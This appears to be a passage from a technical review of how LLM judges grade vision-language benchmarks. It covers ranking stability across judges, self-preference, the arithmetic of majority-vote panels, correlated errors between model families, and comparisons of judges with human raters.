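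*DiffSpot* provides stronger evidence, because its judges ranked all 13 models and some were very close. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B scored 17.6% and 17.5%, a difference of only a few answers out of 4,400. All three judges put the models in the same order, even though the judges' average scores differed by up to 1.6 points. The stricter judges must have lowered the models' scores by very similar amounts.

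The choice of questions affected *DiffSpot*'s ranking more than the choice of judge did. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by the share of changes each one found, using random subsets of the 3,900 screenshot pairs that contained a change. The reported results imply that some subsets of 2,730 screenshot pairs reversed the order of at least two pairs of models.

### Where the order did change

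In *DV-World*, four of the five judges ranked the agents in the same order as people did. GPT-4o swapped the agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lowered its Kendall's tau to 0.8, but these two agents were almost tied. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the Gemini agent 33.1 points and the GPT-4.1 agent 32.8, while GPT-4o gave the Gemini agent 32.0 and the GPT-4.1 agent 33.1.

On the spreadsheet tasks, each agent's score had a standard deviation of about 2 points across four runs. If the runs were independent, the difference between the two agents' averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 0.3-point lead is therefore too small to show which agent is better, so GPT-4o did not necessarily make a mistake by swapping them.

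The published scores also understate how much the judges differed. In the tasks that involve creating new spreadsheet charts or adapting existing ones, half of the score comes from a fixed rule that checks the data values. If two judges' rubric scores differ by 4 points, the final scores differ by only 2.

*Mr.LHDR* shows that judges can agree on most answers and still leave the ranking uncertain. It has 102 questions, so each is worth about one percentage point. Of the 24 pairs of neighbouring systems on the leaderboard, 16 are tied or one correct answer apart. The two judges that disagreed most gave different verdicts on 4.1% of final answers, which would be about four answers per system. If most of those differences favoured one system, they would be enough to change its position.

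Guo, Cao and colleagues warn against treating their results as a complete ranking. GPT-5.5 came first with 43.1% of final answers correct, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 33.3% to 52.9%, which includes the scores of the next three systems.

In a simpler comparison from the same paper, some judges reversed the order. Qwen3-VL-235B answered each question twice, once with the image and once without, and twelve judges graded both sets. All twelve found more correct final answers when the model had the image. On a stricter measure, which also required every intermediate conclusion to be correct, seven judges scored the model higher with the image, two scored it higher without, and three found a tie. No judge found a difference of more than three answers on this measure.

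The unanimous result for final answers also depends on a difference of only three to five answers, which could easily be chance. The agreement of twelve judges doesn't make chance less likely, because they all graded the same answers to the same questions.

### When only part of the score depends on a judge

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compared LLM judges on its benchmark, and scores changed with the choice of judge. The benchmark tests whether models can use information supplied with a question, including charts, maps and long documents. Fixed rules grade most of its 3,443 items, such as multiple-choice questions. LLM judges grade at most 855, or about a quarter. The largest group is 581 items that ask a model to infer a scientific paper's conclusions.

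The effect of a new judge therefore depends on which result a developer uses. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was the best of six models both at finding evidence in the supplied material and at learning new rules or conclusions from it. A different LLM judge could put another model first at learning, because those tasks rely on judges, but it can't change the result for finding evidence, which is determined by fixed rules.

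### Two measures, two rankings

Asking the judge a different question can also change the ranking. *Beyond Accuracy: A Dual-Judge Evaluation Protocol* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of using GPT-4o to interpret UK traffic signs, many of them partly covered. Two judges assessed each description using a reference description written by two of the paper's authors. One judge scored the description from 0 to 10, based on accuracy, completeness and relevance. The other gave a yes or no answer on whether it meant the same as the reference.

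| | Average score, 0 to 10 | Equivalent to the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free step-by-step reasoning | 5.33 | 23.4 |
| Direct description | 4.94 | 22.1 |
| Reasoning in three fixed stages | 4.72 | 27.9 |
| Three specialised agents in sequence | 3.41 | 7.8 |

Reasoning in three fixed stages came third by average score but first by equivalence. The two rankings order four of the six pairs of methods the same way and two differently, so Kendall's tau is only 0.33.

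The judges measured different things, so their disagreement isn't evidence that either was wrong. One reference describes a road as closed to all vehicles, including cars and motorcycles. A description that mentions only cars could earn a fairly good score, but it isn't equivalent. A system that always gives partly correct answers, each worth 6 points, would average 6 and never pass the equivalence test, while one that gives perfect answers half the time and useless ones otherwise would average 5 and pass half the time.

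The two measures often diverged on high-scoring descriptions. Of the 1,181 descriptions that scored above 7, 373 (32%) failed the equivalence test. When no more than 30% of the sign was visible, between 54% and 63% of the high-scoring descriptions failed. If a missing detail could cause harm, the average score would be a poor basis for choosing a system.

An earlier version of the test had produced conflicting rankings because a judge had to match each free-form description to a type of sign, and it recognised the type more reliably in short answers. Noe and colleagues fixed this by requiring every answer to end with a category from a fixed list, so that a script could read the category.

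### Preference grading without a reference answer

Rankings can vary much more when judges choose the answer they prefer without a reference answer. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult requests to text chatbots, in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, from September 2026, found that Kendall's tau between judges' rankings on Arena-Hard ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. If there are no ties, two judges order 29% of model pairs differently at a tau of 0.42 and 6.5% at 0.87.

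In *DiffSpot*, by contrast, tau was 1.00 for every pair of judges. The missing reference answer is a plausible reason for the difference, but the benchmarks also used different models, judges and questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Two judges can rank the same models in opposite orders if they favor different styles. Suppose models X and Y are equally accurate, but X usually writes longer answers. A judge that favors detail might pick X on 60% of questions, while one that favors short answers might pick it on 45%. A larger test won't cancel out this difference, because X's style can affect the judges' choices on nearly every question.

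Open-ended questions about charts can leave judges similar freedom, as the disagreement between GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B over chart captions suggests.

Different judges can still produce similar rankings when they grade without a reference answer. In *MLLM-Bench*, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Self-preference could change a ranking because it gives the same models an advantage on every question. To test for it, Guo, Gu and colleagues compared each judge's score for a model from its own company with the average score from the other two judges, then subtracted the judge's general leniency. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored GPT-6 Astra 3.2 points below the other judges' average, but it was 2.4 points stricter overall, so its adjusted difference was −0.8 points.

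The judges showed no detectable self-preference. The adjusted difference was +0.4 points when Gemini 3.6 Flash graded Gemini 3.8 Flash, +1.1 when Claude Opus 5 graded Claude Fable 5, and −0.4 when Claude Opus 5 graded itself.

The method could understate any bias towards Anthropic's models, because two of the five models used to calculate Claude Opus 5's general leniency are also from Anthropic. If only the other three models count, the differences become +1.3 points for Claude Fable 5 and −0.2 for Claude Opus 5, an average of about half a point, or three answers in 522. That average is small, but a bias of 1.3 points towards one model could still change the order of models with similar scores.

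*DiffSpot* also ranked two of its judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-VL-397B. Under the main judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-VL-397B scored 0.7 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-VL-397B also scored lower than GPT-5.4 when it graded the answers itself, so the order stayed the same even though each judge shared a developer with one of the two models.

In *DV-World*, the judges' model family made little difference to how they compared Gemini and GPT agents. The three Gemini judges put the two Gemini agents ahead of the two GPT agents by an average of 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the two GPT judges put them ahead by 1.3 to 2.2. GPT-4o's swap favoured an OpenAI model over a Google one, which might look like self-preference, but GPT-4.1, another OpenAI judge, ranked itself below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

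*Mr.LHDR* has a more direct conflict of interest, because its main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also graded its own answers in the test with and without images. Guo, Cao and colleagues checked whether it exaggerated the benefit of seeing the image. On their main measure of correct intermediate conclusions, its scores showed a gain of 12.6 points, compared with a median of 15.0 for judges from other companies. This suggests that self-preference didn't inflate the gain. But the check can't rule out inflated scores, because the gain would stay the same if the judge raised its own scores equally with and without the image.

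These results mostly concern judges that compare answers with a reference or detailed rubric, which limits how much they can reward a familiar style. They are weak evidence about self-preference when judges choose between answers without a reference or rubric.

### How much repeated runs matter

If runs are independent, close agreement between two judges also means that each is fairly consistent with itself. The judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* disagreed on only 2.5% to 3.8% of answers, so if any two of them were each run twice, no more than about 4% of their verdicts should change on average. In *Mr.LHDR*, the two closest judges disagreed on 0.3% of final answers, so both must have been very consistent.

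GPT-4V was far less consistent in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it was an older model, ran at a high temperature, and had no reference answer.

Running the answering models again can matter more than running the judge again. The main leaderboard of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* averages three attempts at each question, while the comparison of judges uses one. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge in both, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 4.0 points on the main leaderboard but by 2.3 points in the comparison. The number of attempts thus changed the lead by 1.7 points, almost as much as replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, which changed it by 2.1 points.

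## Do several judges do better than one?

A judge panel combines several judges' verdicts, usually by majority vote, which should cancel out some errors if the judges make different mistakes. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about images that also require outside knowledge. A script accepts any answer that exactly matches the reference answer, and three models from different companies vote on the rest. Whether a panel does better than its best member depends on how accurate the other judges are and how often the judges are wrong on the same items.

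### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three judges each choose between two verdicts and are right on 75% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, so the majority is right on 84.4%. With five such judges, the majority is right on 89.6%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time.

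If the three judges always err on the same items, the vote's accuracy stays at 75%. If they give identical verdicts on half the items and err independently on the other half, the vote is right on 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 84.4% = 79.7% of items.

Voting can also lower accuracy. The vote fails whenever two judges are wrong, so it does worst when errors come in pairs:

| How the three judges' errors overlap | Accuracy of the vote |
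|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same item | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 84.4% |
| Identical verdicts on half the items, independent errors on the rest | 79.7% |
| All three always err together | 75% |
| Exactly two judges err together each time | 62.5% |

Weak judges can hurt a panel even when their errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right on only 86.8% of items. A common remedy is to weight each judge's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. The best judge's vote then has a weight of 2.20, more than the other two combined at 0.85 each, so the panel's verdict is always the same as the best judge's.

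Majority voting makes a shared bias worse. Suppose three judges are each right on only 30% of the pairs in which the more detailed answer is wrong, roughly the rate Zou and colleagues found for GPT-4o. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 21.6% of those pairs. Improving each judge, as BIRCH does, would help more on these pairs than adding judges with the same bias.

Researchers often summarise the overlap in errors as an effective number of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then:

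effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, three judges count as 1.5 independent ones, and even a hundred count as slightly less than 2. But the equivalent number of independent judges doesn't determine how accurate their vote is. If three judges are each 75% accurate and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their majority vote could be anywhere from 65.6% to 84.4% accurate, depending on whether two or all three tend to err together.

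### Shared errors within model families

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often vision-language models make the same errors when they answer questions about images. It covers 17 models from eight families and three sets of short-answer questions: VQAv2 (20,001 general questions), TextVQA (5,000 questions about text in images), and GQA (12,578 questions about objects and their relations).

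| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Error correlation, different families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of the best single model (%) | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Majority vote (%) | 86.25 | 85.67 | 63.72 |
| Vote weighted by accuracy (%) | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Weighted vote, adjusted for families (%) | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |

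Models from the same family made more similar errors, but some of them are near-copies. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL entries are the same 7-billion-parameter model with different extra training, and the two Molmo entries differ only in their prompts. Errors are also highly correlated between families, so choosing judges from different companies would reduce the overlap in errors but not remove most of it.

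Bugaud estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. He calculates this differently from the formula above, which would give fewer than 2 on VQAv2.

The majority vote beat the best single model only on TextVQA. The "misleading" questions are those that the best model got right and the weighted vote got wrong, so the vote's 0% score on them, which Bugaud stresses, is true by definition. The size of the group, which made up 2.5% of VQAv2, 1.5% of TextVQA and 6.5% of GQA, is more informative. On VQAv2, the vote lost about 2.0 points on these questions and gained about 2.2 points on questions that the best model got wrong, so the two nearly cancelled out.

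Bugaud's first correction takes a vote within each model family, then combines the families' answers, weighting each by the family's accuracy. This recovered 18% to 26% of the misleading questions but gave weak families too much influence, and it was less accurate overall than the ordinary weighted vote on VQAv2 and TextVQA. A milder correction roughly halves the combined weight of the five Qwen2.5-VL models and gives more weight to families with a strong member. It improved on the weighted vote by 0.17 to 0.31 points, but on GQA it was only 0.08 points above the best single model. A classifier did better, reaching 66.47% on GQA, but it has to be trained on questions with known answers.

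A panel of eight models, the best from each family, gave similar results to all 17. It came within 0.1 points of the full panel on VQAv2 and matched it on GQA, but was 0.7 points worse on TextVQA.

The models in *Hidden Clones* answered questions rather than judging answers, so the correlations may be different for judges. Shared errors could do more damage in judging, because two judges that are wrong about a pair of answers must have picked the same one, while models that misread an image may give different wrong answers and split their votes.

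Studies of text judges suggest a similar loss of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and their combined vote did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. A significance test should therefore count ten judges' 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers as 100 observations.

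### Adding weak judges to a strong one

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, tested what happens when a panel mixes reliable and unreliable judges. Five models answered questions from a set of 2,400 about 217 short videos, and the judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. They compared these scores with those from a debate between text-only versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which were given the reference answers but not the videos. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

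GPT-4o's agreement with the debate, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41 across the study's eleven question categories. GPT-4o mini and InternVL2 averaged about 0.1. Video-LLaVA's average was close to zero because it gave almost every answer a 4.

Liu and Zhang combined the judges by giving GPT-4o the reviews written by several weaker models and asking it for a final score. GPT-4o's average kappa fell to 0.23, and it did worse in all eleven categories than it had alone. Because GPT-4o chose the final score instead of a majority vote, the result mainly shows that poor reviews can mislead a strong judge. Averaging the scores might have done less damage to the ranking of the answers, since a judge that gives every answer a 4 moves all the averages towards 4 but leaves their order unchanged.

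Liu and Zhang also selected the most reliable judges for each category and concluded that this brought no substantial improvement. Average kappa rose only to 0.30. But selection apparently changed nothing in five of the eleven categories, where the published figures are identical with and without it. In the other six, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.42, which undid most of the harm from using a panel but still fell short of the 0.47 that GPT-4o reached alone.

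This study has no human scores to support its standard. GPT-4o also took part in the reference debate, which may have raised its agreement with the standard when it served as a judge.

### Newer panels for answers about images

A panel of judges did help in a 2026 study by Teja, Khan and colleagues, *Composition, Not Conversation*. Eleven open vision-language models answered 300 questions about photographed scenes, sometimes seeing the whole image and sometimes only separate layers of it. Each model then judged every final answer against a reference answer. Two people labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing the judges' votes.

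The majority vote matched the human verdict on 96.0% of conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge, so voting cut the number of errors from 30 to 16. This gain is more surprising because eight of the eleven judges were Qwen models. One likely reason for the gain is that the judges differed greatly in strictness, and the errors of overly strict and overly lenient judges can offset each other in a vote. The strictest judge accepted 40.4% of answers and the most lenient 72.0%, so these two disagreed on at least 31.6% of conversations.

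Voting also limited self-preference, because each model had only one of the panel's eleven votes on its own answers. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, Teja and colleagues found that all eleven models favoured their own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model.

The cost was high. Grading about 158,000 conversations took 1.74 million verdicts, eleven times as many as with a single judge.

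How a panel combines its verdicts can matter as much as which models are on it. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) had five small open models judge the explanations that image classifiers give for their decisions. Each explanation was a short list of visual concepts, and every judge scored it from 1 to 9. The researchers either turned each judge's scores into a preference between two explanations and took a majority vote, or added up all the judges' scores and picked the explanation with the higher total.

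| Agreement with people (%) | Clear human preferences only | Human ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 63.3 | 57.5 |
| Majority vote | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Sum of scores | 70.7 | 56.9 |

The vote did worse than the best judge on both measures. It returned a tie whenever no verdict had a majority, which counted as an error if people had a clear preference. Adding the scores produces fewer ties and reflects how strongly each judge preferred one explanation. But its advantage disappeared when the comparison included pairs that people considered tied, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding ties.

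Panels help less when their best member is already accurate or the task is easy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, compared small text judges that had reference answers. The best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and required three times as many model runs. Having judges debate made them less accurate, and even the best debate, between three copies of one model, scored 0.77 points below that model alone.

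The three text judges used by Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, almost never disagreed on short factual answers to questions about images. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.992. In *Chartographer*, the three judges split on 2.8% of decisions about chart answers, and each judge differed from the majority on an average of 0.9% of all decisions.

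No published study seems to have compared a panel of judges with its best member on open-ended answers about charts. The best member may also be hard to identify. *Beyond Single Plots* (2026) compared three judges with people on questions about images with several charts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed most with people on the answers of five models, and GPT-4.1 agreed most on the answers of the other two.

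### What to do with a split verdict

A three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote produce the same winner, so a developer who records only the winner loses a useful sign of which items are doubtful.

For pairwise comparisons, a simple first step is to swap the answers and run the judges again. In *CBX-Bench*'s pairwise tests, swapping the explanations changed 17.2% to 33.2% of preferences, depending on the judge. The panel can discard the vote of a judge whose verdict changes, which may leave the others in agreement. If a three-judge panel splits on 20% of pairs, rerunning only those pairs adds 20% more judge calls, whereas running every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Rerunning only the split pairs misses cases in which all the judges agree because they share a position bias. Showing different judges different orders from the start reduces that risk.

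A third judge can also serve as a tie-breaker. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass-or-fail verdicts. Gemini and Claude disagreed on 22.1% of items, more than any other pair. If GPT-5.4 had judged only the items on which those two disagreed, the outcome would have been the same as a full vote. The panel would have needed 2.22 verdicts per item on average instead of 3, or 26% fewer.

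A person can decide the cases on which the judges split, but this is practical only if splits are rare. The eleven judges in the study by Teja and colleagues were unanimous on 27.8% of conversations. The majority was right on 99.1% of those and on 94.8% of the rest. Sending every split to a person would have caught 15 of the panel's 16 errors, but would have meant checking 289 of the 400 conversations. Checking 289 at random would have caught about 12 errors. A developer with so many splits could send only the closest votes to a person, although Teja and colleagues don't report how accuracy varied with the margin of the vote.

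A panel may leave some comparisons unresolved, and the order of two models is safe only if the lead is larger than the number of unresolved comparisons. Suppose model X wins 55 comparisons, model Y wins 30, and 15 are unresolved. X stays ahead even if Y wins all 15. If the counts are 48, 40 and 12, Y could overtake X. Counting the 12 as ties would hide this uncertainty.

### When people disagree too

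Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, as in the electric bicycle example, where both verdicts are defensible. If a developer adds three more judges to those two, the majority will depend on how many give completeness more weight than correctness. Stating which criterion matters more would resolve the disagreement better than a vote.

People disagree on such comparisons too. In *CBX-Bench*, three people compared each pair of explanations. They were unanimous on only 31.4% of the 900 comparisons and had no majority on 12.1%. The panel's summed scores matched 70.7% of all clear preferences and 83.3% of the unanimous ones.

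Researchers usually combine human ratings into one label and measure how often a judge matches it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this can make a judge look as good as people, or better, on items where people disagree. They reanalysed ratings of code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change) and code readability. None of the tasks involved images.

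A judge can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, partly because a combined label contains less noise than one person's rating. Suppose three people each give the right verdict on 90% of items, choosing between two options with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, but their majority verdict is right on 97.2%. A judge that is also right on 90%, with errors independent of theirs, will match that majority on 87.8% of items, although it is no more accurate than any one of them.

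He and colleagues therefore held out each person in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. On the commit messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change had an alpha of 0.63 with the combined label, while the people's alpha with one another was 0.40. But a held-out person's alpha with the median of the others was 0.57, and the difference between that and GPT-4's 0.63 was not statistically significant.

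Choosing items because people disagreed on them creates a second distortion. This selection lowers agreement among those raters, but it doesn't put a judge that played no part in it at the same disadvantage. To test this, He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place for code summaries and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed. The held-out person seemed to beat the other raters by 0.39 to 0.48 points of alpha, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same items. Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out people on all three tasks.

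Newer models and multi-agent methods did not consistently match a held-out person. On readability, two methods that combine several judgments from GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person and 0.17 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, the same two methods scored 0.37 and −0.04, compared with 0.78 for a held-out person.

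*Diagram-MMU* (2026), a study of answers about images, reports a kappa of 0.937 between its judge and the consensus of three annotators, and 0.915 among the annotators themselves. The judge is close to the consensus, but these figures don't show that it matches people as well as another person would. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the consensus of the others. He et al. recommend at least four raters for this, because setting aside one of three leaves two, who have no majority if they disagree.
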